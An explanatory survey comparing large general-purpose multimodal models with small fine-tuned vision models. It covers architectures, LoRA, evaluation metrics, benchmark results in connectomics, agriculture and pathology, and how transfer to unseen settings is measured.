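# Large general-purpose multimodal models and small fine-tuned models for specialised visual tasks: accuracy, transfer, cost and oversight

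## The models compared and how each is fitted to a visual task

An organisation that needs a computer to answer one narrow question about many images has two broad options. It can write instructions for a large general-purpose multimodal model, trained on text, images and often sound across a huge range of subjects, and send it the images one by one. Or it can train a smaller model on images that its own staff have labelled. The smaller model often does as well or better on images like those in its training set, but it is much less certain to do so at a new site, with a new instrument or on a new population.

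To map the wiring of a brain, neuroscience laboratories use software to trace each neuron through stacks of electron-microscope images. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of language models on this kind of work, describes two common errors the software makes. Split errors leave one neuron in separate pieces, and merge errors join pieces of different neurons. People then go through the images and correct the errors, which took about three million edits for FlyWire, a map of the fly brain. Each edit starts with a small decision, often a yes or no, about a few images.

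*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of model. A farm or a factory would have much the same options. The first is a specialist network, a small vision-only model that gives one fixed kind of output. ResNet-50, for example, has roughly 25 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The second is a fine-tuned vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together. Its developer has published the weights, and the laboratory trains it further on its own labelled images. The third is a frontier model, one of the strongest general-purpose multimodal models of its time, which the laboratory uses through a provider's paid interface and steers only through the prompt.

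### From image to answer

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter gives a high number where the pixels fit its pattern. Further layers apply filters to those numbers, combining edges into textures and textures into shapes. The network then condenses the results into one list of numbers, the image's features, and an output layer turns the features into one score per class. A vision transformer also produces features, but it starts by cutting the image into square patches (a 224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches gives 256 of them). It turns each patch into a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using the others, so that distant parts of the image can influence each other.

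The output layer determines which question a network can answer. A network with outputs for "synapse" and "no synapse" cannot identify which side of the synapse sends the signal. To get that information, the laboratory needs new labels, a new output layer and usually a second network.

Contrastive VLMs do not need a fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known one, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce lists of numbers in the same space. Training compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, raising the similarity of the N true pairs and lowering that of the N² − N false ones. The batch size was 32,768, which gives over a billion false pairs per batch. To classify a new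 image, the user writes a short description of each class and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the image's. Used this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained.

Microscope images are very different from those in ImageNet, though. *MicroCLIP* (2026), which presents a contrastive VLM built for microscope images, also tested the general CLIP on 160 images, using five structures inside cells as the possible labels. CLIP labelled 20 images correctly (12.5%), while random guessing would get about 32 right.

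Generative VLMs write an answer instead of scoring a list. The usual design has three parts, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version called LLaVA. A vision encoder (CLIP's, in this case) turns the image into features. A connector, here a single matrix, converts those features into the same form as the numbers a language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the user's question as one sequence and produces the reply word by word. Liu and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed throughout training. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images, then the connector and language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and replies.

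Newer open-weight models mostly elaborate on this design. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family with the same three parts, in which a two-layer connector compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one unit of input for the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has no separate vision encoder and feeds raw image patches to the language model through a single matrix of 35 million weights. Providers of frontier models publish far less about their designs, so outsiders can't tell how closely those models follow the pattern.

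The components that a generative VLM adds to its vision encoder make it more flexible, but they can also lose information. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, gave 15 generative VLMs multiple-choice questions about flowers, pet breeds, dishes and ImageNet objects, then tested several of the VLMs' vision encoders the same way. The VLM Molmo scored 68.4%, while its encoder, working alone as a contrastive model, scored 86.7%. Even the best VLM in the group, Qwen2-VL, scored 4.6 points below its encoder. So a VLM can answer wrongly even when its encoder's output contains the features that distinguish two similar flowers. All 15 models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters and most are now old, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

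Models that do equally well on general questions about images can differ widely on fine-grained ones. Two of the VLMs that Ghosh and colleagues tested averaged nearly 48% on general questions, but one scored 77.3% on the fine-grained test and the other 58.1%. For a laboratory whose only task is to tell two similar grey blobs apart, the fine-grained score is the better guide.

### Ways of fitting a model to the task

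Zero-shot use, the cheapest method, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The laboratory writes instructions and sends them with the image. Li and colleagues' prompt for the synapse check gives the scale of the image, describes what membranes and vesicles look like, defines a synapse, and ends "Answer with exactly one word: yes or no." They counted any reply without a usable answer as wrong. Few-shot use puts some labelled examples before the question; Li and colleagues used four, two for each answer. The weights still don't change, so the examples must be sent with every new image.

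A linear probe needs more labels but very little computing. The laboratory runs its labelled images through a frozen network, keeps the features, and trains a simple classifier on them. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) uses logistic regression on CLIP's image features. The regression learns one weight per feature, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. *Evaluating Vision Foundation Models for Pixel and Object Classification in Microscopy* (Teuber, Archit and colleagues, 2026) compares general vision models with microscopy-specific ones in much this way, pairing their features with simple classifiers and with a somewhat richer probe that learns which parts of the image to weight. A probe can only use distinctions that the frozen features already contain, so it cannot separate two kinds of cell if the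 network maps them to nearly the same numbers.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. This is routine for specialist networks, and Li and colleagues did it by taking networks already trained on general images and training them further on microscope images. Full fine-tuning is more awkward for a model with billions of weights, because each task produces another complete copy of the model and training requires storing several extra numbers in memory for every weight adjusted.

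LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, gets round this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights frozen and learning a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies it by

W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin they are, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. This size is realistic because *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) gives 4,096 as the width of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. W then holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning adjusts them all.

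At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable weights, which is one 128th of the number in the full matrix, or about 0.8%. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula as rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. But because A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16 and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, the correction can change the output in only 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting to one task needs few directions, and in their tests on language tasks LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning.

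B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the user can add the correction into W, and the adapted model then runs at the same speed as the original. The user can instead keep the corrections for different tasks separate and swap them. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 on some of the matrices.

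Li and colleagues used rank 16 and α = 32, which doubles the correction, and applied it only to the language model. Where a VLM had a vision encoder, they froze it. Fine-tuning therefore changed how the language model used the visual features but not the features themselves, whereas their specialist networks could learn new features from the microscope images. A laboratory can't attach its own probe or adapter to a frontier model behind a paid interface, because the provider holds the weights.

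### Scoring the answers

Papers in this area report different scores, and the choice of score can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10 of 100 images show a fault. Model A flags 8 of the 10 faulty images but also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 sound ones. Model B answers "no fault" every time. Model B has the higher accuracy (90% against 80%), but Model A has the higher recall, the share of faulty images flagged (80% against 0%).

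| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is the share of all images a model gets right, and by that measure Model B scores highest, although it is useless. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares it gets right within each class. Model B gets 100% of sound images right and 0% of faulty ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from flipping a coin. Without fine-tuning, many of the open models in Li and colleagues' tests also gave one fixed answer whatever the image.

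F1 also penalises false alarms. For a given class, it is twice the number of correct detections, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. Model A's F1 is 16 / (16 + 18 + 2) = 0.44 for faults and 144 / (144 + 2 + 18) = 0.88 for sound images. Macro-F1 is the average across classes, here 0.66. The F1 for faults is low because only 8 of the 26 images Model A flags have real faults, which balanced accuracy hides.

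AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a graded score for each image rather than a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. There are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs here, so if Model A orders 792 of them correctly, its AUROC is 0.88. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an image, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but someone must still choose a threshold before a model can be used. Specialist networks normally produce graded scores, but a generative VLM that replies "yes" provides one only if the user can access the probability it gave to that word.

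### Small and specialised are separate properties

A model's size and its specialisation are separate properties. ResNet-50 trained on synapses is small and specialised. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters on the same synapses, which produced a large specialised model. The smallest Gemma 4, at 2.3 billion effective parameters, is general and handles questions about charts, documents and medical images with no extra training. When a small fine-tuned model beats a large prompted one, the reason may be the labelled images used in fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence that size is unimportant.

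What counts as a small model changes quickly. By Google DeepMind's figures, the Gemma 4 model with 4.5 billion effective parameters beats the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model on three of four vision benchmarks and roughly ties on the fourth, although the newer model had the advantage of writing out its reasoning before answering. Size still makes a large difference within a generation. On a test of expert medical questions with images, Gemma 4 scores rise from 23.5 for the smallest model to 61.3 for the largest. The largest model has both a bigger vision encoder and a bigger language model, so these scores can't show which accounts for the improvement.

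*Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025) isolates the effect of language model size. It compares VLMs built around language models of 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, with the same vision encoder, connector design and training data. Performance fell most on tasks that depend heavily on the image itself. Going from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters cut performance by 48% on grounding, which means locating the object that a phrase describes, and by 38% on a test of which images look alike. Scores on science questions and general questions about images fell only modestly.

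Endo and Yeung-Levy tested whether small language models struggle to extract visual details or only to reason about them. They split the work between two models. One described the relevant details of the image, and the other answered from that description without receiving the image. Shrinking only the describing model from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points on familiar kinds of task and by 7 on an outside benchmark, about as much as shrinking the answering model did. Describing models from two other families, Gemma 3 and InternVL2.5, showed the same pattern when their language models shrank. Extracting details from the encoder's features evidently requires capacity in the language model, which fits the gap that Ghosh and colleagues found between VLMs and their own encoders.

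ImageNet was an exception to the pattern: the smallest model did very well on it, even though nobody can classify those pictures without looking at them. Endo and Yeung-Levy attribute this to the simplicity of the perception involved and to the large share of ImageNet examples in the training data. More broadly, they hypothesise that general training requires many different visual skills, and that a small language model has room for fewer of them. To test this, they trained a small describing model on 382,000 further examples of one skill, writing down the details relevant to a question. Its score on familiar tasks rose from 77.6 to 82.8. More data alone could produce a gain like that, but a version trained on only those examples also beat one trained on about two million others, 78.0 to 75.0. On the outside benchmark, it scored very slightly lower.

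If the hypothesis is right, a small model is less of a risk for a laboratory with a single question than the grounding result suggests, because all of the model's capacity can be used for one skill. Li and colleagues' synapse tests are consistent with this. After LoRA fine-tuning, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters matched or beat the 27-billion-parameter version on all four tests.

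## When a small trained model matches a frontier model on the task it was trained for

A claim that a small model matches a frontier model means little unless both were tested on the same images with the same set of labels. It also needs a margin for what counts as a match, such as two percentage points, and an estimate of the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of images. Readers also need to know which frontier model was used and how many labelled images the small model was trained on, because frontier models differ a lot and a small model may have learned from ten images or ten thousand.

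Such a match covers only images from the same setting as the small model's training images. *WasteBench* (2026), which compares detectors on six datasets of rubbish, gives an idea of how much the setting matters. Its main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and here accepts a predicted box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A small YOLO26 detector averaged 0.692 when trained on images from the same dataset as the test images, and 0.368 when trained on the other five datasets. OWLv2, a detector that looks for whatever objects the user names, averaged 0.424 zero-shot, which is below the first of those scores but above the second.

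The medical study *LLM is Not All You Need* (Raval, Pandit and Upadhyay, 2026) can be used to test an apparent match against all four conditions. It compared a specialist network, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and a LoRA-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters on two image tasks.

| Model | Skin lesions (2 classes, 528 test images) | Respiratory disease (5 classes, 160 test images) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist network | 82.8% | 48.1% |
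| Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot | 58.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3, LoRA | 54.5% | 36.9% |

On skin lesions, the specialist network got 437 images right and Gemini got 311, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. The tie on respiratory disease is much weaker evidence. The two models got 77 and 78 images right out of 160, and with so few images the 95% interval around each score extends about 8 points in either direction, so there could easily be a real gap of several points. The specialist network for this task was also weak. It was a ResNet-50 with its original layers frozen and only a new output layer trained, on 560 images. Both models beat the 20% expected from guessing, but they were wrong more than half the time, so a clinic could use neither.

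Gemma probably came last more because of how it was trained than because of the model itself. Raval and colleagues trained it with LoRA at rank 4 for a single pass through the images. When they trained longer on a separate task, predicting diabetes from written patient records, accuracy rose from 66.6% after one pass to 81.4% after five and 83.5% after ten. Doubling the rank didn't help. They didn't try longer training on the images, but that training may well have stopped too early too. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast and cheap model from 2025, so the skin result can't show how a frontier model of late 2026 would do.

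### Who had the labels

The medical table also mixes two kinds of comparison. The specialist network and Gemma both learned from labelled images, while Gemini got only a prompt, so comparing the specialist with Gemini tests something different from comparing it with Gemma. People often confuse these comparisons with each other and with a third, in which the large model gets a few labelled images in its prompt.

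*Trained against zero-shot* is by far the most common comparison. *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* (2026), which tests VLMs on plots of brief radio flashes from space, puts the difference in one line of algebra. Any of these models computes an answer as

ŷ = g(f(x))

where x is the image, f turns it into features and g turns the features into an answer. Training a specialist detector fits both f and g to labelled examples of the task. In a zero-shot VLM, f stays as general training left it, and the prompt does the job of g. The paper says plainly that its comparison "favors the specialized detector in terms of access to information". An organisation deciding whether to label some images needs exactly this comparison. But it can't show that small networks are better suited to the task, because the labels alone could explain the result.

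Training on labelled images can greatly improve a detector's accuracy. *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) includes YOLO-World, which, like OWLv2, searches for objects that the user names. Zero-shot, YOLO-World found fewer than 1% of the bluebirds in the study's photographs. After fine-tuning, it found 90%, and its F1 rose from 0.017 to 0.937, the highest of any detector in the study. Anyone who compared only the zero-shot version with a trained detector would have ruled out the model that achieved the highest F1 once fine-tuned.

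*Trained against few-shot* gives labelled images to both sides, but the large model gets them only in its prompt. There is less evidence on this comparison, and what exists suggests that prompting helps little. Ranario, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report*, tried a more elaborate form of few-shot prompting with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The model answered questions about labelled farm images, received the right answers, and wrote down what it should have looked for. It then condensed these notes into a guide, revised the guide over ten rounds, and received it in the prompt for every later question. Accuracy rose by at most 3.1 points on three kinds of task and fell on the fourth, identifying species. On detection, F1 rose from 0.412 to 0.421.

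The same study found that the model's vision encoder already held much of the necessary information. A linear probe on the frozen encoder reached a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.78, about level with DINOv3, a strong vision-only network. This isn't a fair comparison with the written guide, because the probe was trained on the same datasets as the test images and the guide came from other datasets. Still, the result agrees with Ghosh and colleagues' finding that VLMs scored below their own encoders on flowers and pets. Labels seem to help more when they are used to train a simple classifier on the encoder's features than when they are turned into written advice.

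The small model's training method also matters a great deal when labels are scarce. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (Islam, 2026) compared several methods using five labelled images for each of ten look-alike classes, such as similar cars or breeds of cat. Fine-tuning the part of a detector that produces its predictions gave an average F1 of 35.2 out of 100 over four datasets. Training a separate classifier on the network's frozen features gave 71.2. Islam picked the best of seven versions of that classifier using the test labels, which inflates its score, but probably not by 36 points. A study that used the weaker method for its small trained model could make a frontier model look much better than it is.

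Only the *trained against trained* comparison tests the small model's design. Li and colleagues made it for connectomics by fine-tuning specialist networks and VLMs on the same microscope images. *One state, many questions* (Ge and Qiu, 2026) made it for breast tissue, comparing a 10-million-parameter component that reads the features of a frozen pathology encoder with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fine-tuned with LoRA. The small component was more accurate on cell types and cell counts, and the VLM was more accurate on the size of nuclei and the surrounding tissue. Averaging their answers worked best. When both models are trained on labelled data, the small one loses much of its advantage, and which is more accurate can change from question to question.

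### Ten labelled images per class

A much larger comparison of trained and zero-shot models comes from agriculture. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight VLMs with 12 to 74 billion parameters. Of the datasets, 220 are for classification, with a total of 1,832 classes covering diseases, pests, plant species and grades of ripeness. For comparison, they trained YOLO11, a small specialist network, on 10 labelled images per class.

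YOLO11 classified 77.3% of images correctly, compared with 54.9% for the best VLM, and the 95% intervals (75.0 to 79.5 and 52.2 to 57.6) do not overlap. YOLO11 also scored higher on detection, 37.5% to 24.7%, and on segmentation, 51.4% to 30.6%, although the segmentation score only measures whether a box around each region was in the right place. With 5 images per class instead of 10, YOLO11 scored 70.2% on classification and still beat every VLM on every task.

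The team trained a single classification network on ten images per class from all 220 datasets together, about 18,250 images. Classes with the same name shared a label, so images of powdery mildew on one crop could help the network recognise it on another. A grower with ten photographs of each of six diseases would have only sixty images to train on. Some of the 22-point lead may come from pooling the datasets.

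The multiple-choice format, on the other hand, put the VLMs at a disadvantage. Each question listed up to four classes, then "None of the above" and "I don't know". In 30% of questions the team had removed the right class, which made "None of the above" correct, whereas the right class was never missing from YOLO11's options. But this disadvantage doesn't account for the gap. On questions that did list the right class, with wrong options from the same dataset, the best of the eight VLMs would have reached 72.8% even if all its "None of the above" answers had been correct.

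When the team asked about the same images without a list of options, accuracy fell by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and the best VLM named the right class for 35.6% of images. Another language model graded these answers, and matching the text by software instead would have raised the scores by 4.7 to 17.4 points. Species identification was the hardest task for the VLMs in this format, at 14.6% on average, but the easiest for YOLO11, at 79.5%, so the images must be fairly easy to tell apart. Many of these datasets distinguish close relatives or cultivars, sometimes under abbreviated or coded names, and a VLM can't use general knowledge to produce a code made up for one dataset. YOLO11 had the list of classes and only needed to pick one.

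The VLMs were also poor at rejecting a list that lacked the right answer. With plausible options, such as other diseases of the same crop, they chose a wrong class for 31.8% to 60.2% of these questions, and five of the eight did so more often than they answered "None of the above". Most of the models rejected the list more often when the options came from other datasets, which are easier to rule out, but they then also rejected it more often when it contained the right answer. The ranking of the models depends on the share of questions that lack the right answer. On lists with options from other datasets, Muse-Glimmer-30B would come first if half the questions lacked it and fourth if a tenth did. An ordinary specialist network is even worse at rejecting such lists, since it always picks one of its classes unless somebody adds a way for it to decline.

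Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. Over three runs with different random seeds, a model's overall accuracy on the main tasks had a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points, yet the models gave the same answer in all three runs for only 44% to 84% of the multiple-choice questions. When the team shuffled the options into five different orders, the models gave the same answer every time for 27% to 64% of the questions. Roughly as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which kept the averages steady, but a grower who sends in one photograph of a sick plant depends on a single answer.

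The benchmark's main limitation is that it includes no frontier models. Ranario and colleagues chose VLMs that run on one 48-gigabyte graphics card, and did not test few-shot prompts or fine-tuned VLMs. They note that a VLM fine-tuned on the same few labels might close the gap.

### Frontier models that have to draw the answer

Tang, Xu and colleagues' *MarrBench* (2026) compares frontier models with specialist networks. It gives agents, meaning models that work in many steps and can write and run code, 54 classic vision tasks, such as outlining cells or marking what changed between two pictures. The agent can look at the image any number of times, zoom in, and overlay a coordinate grid, but its code never gets the image. This prevents it from running an edge detector or a segmentation network on the image and submitting the result, as an agent normally could. Instead, it has to write a program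 that draws the answer from scratch. The benchmark runs that program on a machine without the image and compares the drawing with the correct one. It also rejects programs that contain encoded pictures or very long lists of numbers.

Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.2 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 60.2 each. The intervals for these three overlap heavily. The next model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 37.8. Within the same tasks, all ten models scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher for getting the rough content right than for getting the pixels right. On a photograph of a circuit board, for instance, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked a blob of solder joining two tracks but missed a track that was too thin. Gemini found both defects after looking at the board 70 times.

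Tang and colleagues also ran specialist methods on these tasks. On tracing the blood vessels of the retina, a U-Net (a convolutional network that labels every pixel) scored 97.5 and the best agent scored 18.8. On turning an image the right way up, a specialist scored 92.8 and the best agent 84.7. On optical flow (working out how each part of a scene moved between two frames), a specialist scored 60.3 and the best agent 57.4.

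None of these pairs meets the definition of a match or of a clear win. The specialists got the pixels directly, which the agents' programs never did, and they ran on only the first test input of each task. A three-point difference on one input has no meaningful confidence interval. Of the 34 task-specific methods, 7 fitted their task exactly, 12 were stand-ins built for something similar, and 15 were improvised. The best non-agent method for each task, including conventional image-processing programs, averaged only 24.6 over all 54 tasks. On tasks such as drawing the floor plan of a partly hidden room, generic methods scored between 0.03 and 7.1. A specialist can be almost perfect on the exact task it was built for, but many of these tasks have no such specialist.

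The drawing rule also explains much of the retina result. Retinal vessels form a branching tree of very thin lines, and an agent has to reproduce the whole tree by writing coordinates. The top three models' programs averaged between 259 and 496 numbers across all tasks, which isn't many for a retina. An agent might perceive most of the vessels and still draw them a few pixels off. *MarrBench* therefore measures both unaided perception and the skill of turning it into a drawing. In a clinic, the same agent could run the U-Net, and Tang and colleagues accept that their rule leaves out this kind of use.

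### Which tasks still favour a small model

Some older gaps have closed or reversed. In September 2026, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other frontier models on 55 benchmarks, with tools allowed on some. The table compares Astra's score with a named comparator's on seven kinds of task. The measures differ from row to row, so scores can be compared only within a row.

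| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in photographs | 89.1 | 78.4 (Rex-Omni) |
| Segmenting objects in photographs | 81.3 | 77.0 (SAM 3 Agent) |
| Locating structures in 3D medical scans | 73.9 | 59.4 (M3D-LaMed) |
| Locating body joints | 75.2 | 83.6 (ViTPose++) |
| Locating findings on chest X-rays | 61.5 | 81.8 (RadVLM) |
| Locating described objects in aerial images | 26.4 | 75.5 (RSRefSeg 2) |
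| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 (HoVer-NeXt) |

The choice of comparators limits what these results show about specialist networks. Rex-Omni and SAM 3 Agent are general tools for finding whatever a user describes, so in the top two rows Astra beat other generalists on general photographs. Neither is equivalent to a detector that a factory has trained on pictures of its own parts. M3D-LaMed is a VLM from 2024 built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and a newer specialist might do better. Not all frontier models did as well as Astra, either. On object detection, Qwen 3.8-Max came close with 87.0, but Fable 5 scored 31.1.

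The results in the bottom rows are harder to explain away. All six frontier models scored between 14.1 and 23.8 on pathology, where human experts score 82.0. In Rasheed and colleagues' examples, Astra could find and outline cell nuclei quite well but mixed up their types. General training includes few images that require telling one stained nucleus from another, so a network trained on a few thousand labelled nuclei has an advantage. In the aerial images, the targets are also very small. More reasoning doesn't reliably help, and it raised the cost by up to 13 times, sometimes for only a small gain.

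The type of answer matters as well as the type of image. Ge and Qiu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to classify single cells in breast tissue, showing it which cell to classify and listing the possible types. It got 66.8% right, and a specialist model trained on that dataset got 72.7%. That gap is far smaller than the pathology gap in the table. The two tests use different scores and tissue, but one likely reason is that Opus 5.5 didn't have to find and outline every nucleus first.

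Very large images cause a separate problem, because a frontier model cannot take them in all at once. A typical slide in Ge and Qiu's collection has about 14,000 tiles, so Opus 5.5 got a thumbnail and six tiles. It identified the type of cancer on 65.9% of slides, against 93.3% for a classifier trained on labelled slides. For necrosis (dead tissue), the figures were 55.8% and 82.9%. Yet on single tiles, Opus 5.5 separated dead tissue from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, so it could recognise dead tissue but saw too little of the slide. It still matched the trained classifier on mitotic activity, a measure of how fast cells divide, with 77.9% to 77.0%.

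A small trained model is therefore likely to be the better choice when the answer must be accurate to the pixel, the objects are tiny or spread over a huge image, the images look unlike ordinary photographs, or the labels are fixed in advance. Fixed labels help most when they follow local conventions that are hard to convey in a prompt, as with the coded plant names. The frontier model is better for everyday scenes, questions that draw on general knowledge, and tasks for which nobody has labelled anything yet. It is also more convenient when the questions keep changing.

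Many real tasks have features from both lists, and for these the two kinds of model can be used together. Ge and Qiu tested this on 995 questions that combine several findings, such as whether a tumour is high-grade and has also invaded nearby vessels. Opus 5.5 scored 69% when it examined the slide directly. It scored 76% when it could query their small pathology model with simpler questions and combine the answers. Classifiers trained separately on each combination reached 78%, but every new combination would need its own labels and training run.

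## What counts as an unseen setting, and how transfer to it is measured

Transfer is how well a model performs a task in a setting absent from its training for that task. The small rubbish detector in *WasteBench* did far worse when its training and test images came from different datasets. Such datasets can differ in several ways at once, including the camera, the country, the kinds of rubbish and the amount of clutter, so a test of transfer has to establish what changed.

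| Change | Example | Does it test transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| New place | A crop-disease model moves to a farm in another region | Yes |
| New instrument | A laboratory replaces its microscope | Yes |
| New population | A skin-lesion model trained on adults meets children | Yes |
| Harder instances | The scenes become more crowded | Only in part |
| New classes | A pest arrives that the training images lacked | No, the list of answers has changed |
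| New task | A synapse detector must say which way the signal runs | No, the question has changed |

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, a test of VLMs on unusual images, give the usual formal distinction. Write x for an image and y for its label. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the right answer for any given image does not:

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

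Under semantic shift, the test data includes classes that the training data lacked. New places, instruments and populations are mostly cases of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels is assumed to stay the same. That assumption often fails in practice. Two hospitals may grade the same tissue differently, and a model that learned one hospital's grading rule will then score lower at the other, even if it identifies the tissue's features well.

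Each class may also be more or less common in a new population. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of diseased plants and 80% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 81% on a farm where a tenth of the plants are diseased and 85% on a farm where half are, even though its accuracy on each class is the same on both farms. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two class accuracies, is 85% on both, which makes it a safer score for comparing places.

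A model's success with one kind of change is weak evidence that it will handle another. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found that some training methods consistently help with changes in texture and fine image detail but not with geographic changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, at most weakly predicted robustness to differences between real collections of photographs. Adding noise to a laboratory's old images is therefore no substitute for testing the model on images from a new microscope.

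The labelled examples in a few-shot prompt also come from a particular setting. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* that such examples can significantly improve results on unfamiliar kinds of image. But the method was vulnerable when the examples and the test images came from different domains or had a different mix of labels, so a laboratory that changes its microscope should also change the examples in its prompt.

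### Is a larger maze unfamiliar, or just harder?

Harder instances of a familiar task are difficult to classify as seen or unseen. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents VisRO, a program that draws 24 kinds of visual puzzle and calculates the answers. The main experiments use six kinds: counting overlapping objects, following coloured pipes, reading overlapping symbols, using metro maps, solving mazes and tracing tangled paths. Each kind has 100,000 training images and two test sets of 600 images. The in-distribution set has the same four difficulty levels as the training images, while the out-of-distribution set has harder puzzles, or puzzles with new drawing rules or a new look.

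Block counting, one of the other 18 kinds, shows why this is hard to interpret. At the hardest training level, the structures have a base of 4 × 5 blocks and are at most five blocks high. The out-of-distribution structures have a base of 5 × 5 and are up to six blocks high. They are absent from training, but they would also be harder to count even for someone who had practised on thousands of them. A larger maze would also be harder to solve, even with practice.

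Training a second model can separate the effect of a setting being harder from the effect of it being unseen. Suppose a model trained on small mazes solves 90% of small ones and 50% of large ones, while a model trained on both sizes solves 90% and 75%. Large mazes are then 15 points harder even with training, and only the other 25 points of the drop, which come from the lack of training on large mazes, are a failure of transfer. The calculation is rough, since training on large mazes might also be less effective per image, but it is better than attributing the whole 40 points to the new setting.

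Human accuracy is another point of comparison. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that people do about as well on ImageNet-V2, a close re-creation of the ImageNet test set, as on the original, so greater difficulty is a poor explanation for a model's lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses people's accuracy to judge how unusual a distortion makes an image. Turning images upside down changed people's accuracy significantly (adjusted p = 0.004), but one mild distortion did not (p = 0.75). This method works well for everyday objects but much less well for stained tissue, because most people would fail on the familiar images too.

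Some tests add to the confusion by defining unfamiliar images as those that existing models get wrong. Lin and colleagues ran several contrastive VLMs over public images and looked for objects that the VLMs matched poorly with their names. Objects that all the VLMs matched poorly became the "hard" set, and those that only some matched poorly became the "simple" set. People then checked the results. The method works even when a model's training data is secret, and Lin and colleagues report negligible overlap with the training data of open models. But an object can be hard to match because it is tiny or half hidden, even if training included thousands like it. A low score on such a test is therefore good evidence that a model performs poorly on difficult images, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform at a new site.

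Even a test set labelled "in-distribution" can contain something new. In VisRO's counting task, both test sets use icons that never appear in the training images, so a model has to handle unfamiliar objects to do well on either. The in-distribution set matches the training images in difficulty and drawing rules.

### Unseen by whom?

Whether a setting is new depends on what the model was trained on. A laboratory that fine-tunes a specialist network can list the images it used, but most providers of frontier models publish no such list. If a frontier model does well on slides from a distant hospital, it may have transferred well, or its training data may have included that hospital's published slides. Nobody outside the company can rule out this second possibility, called contamination, by inspecting the training data.

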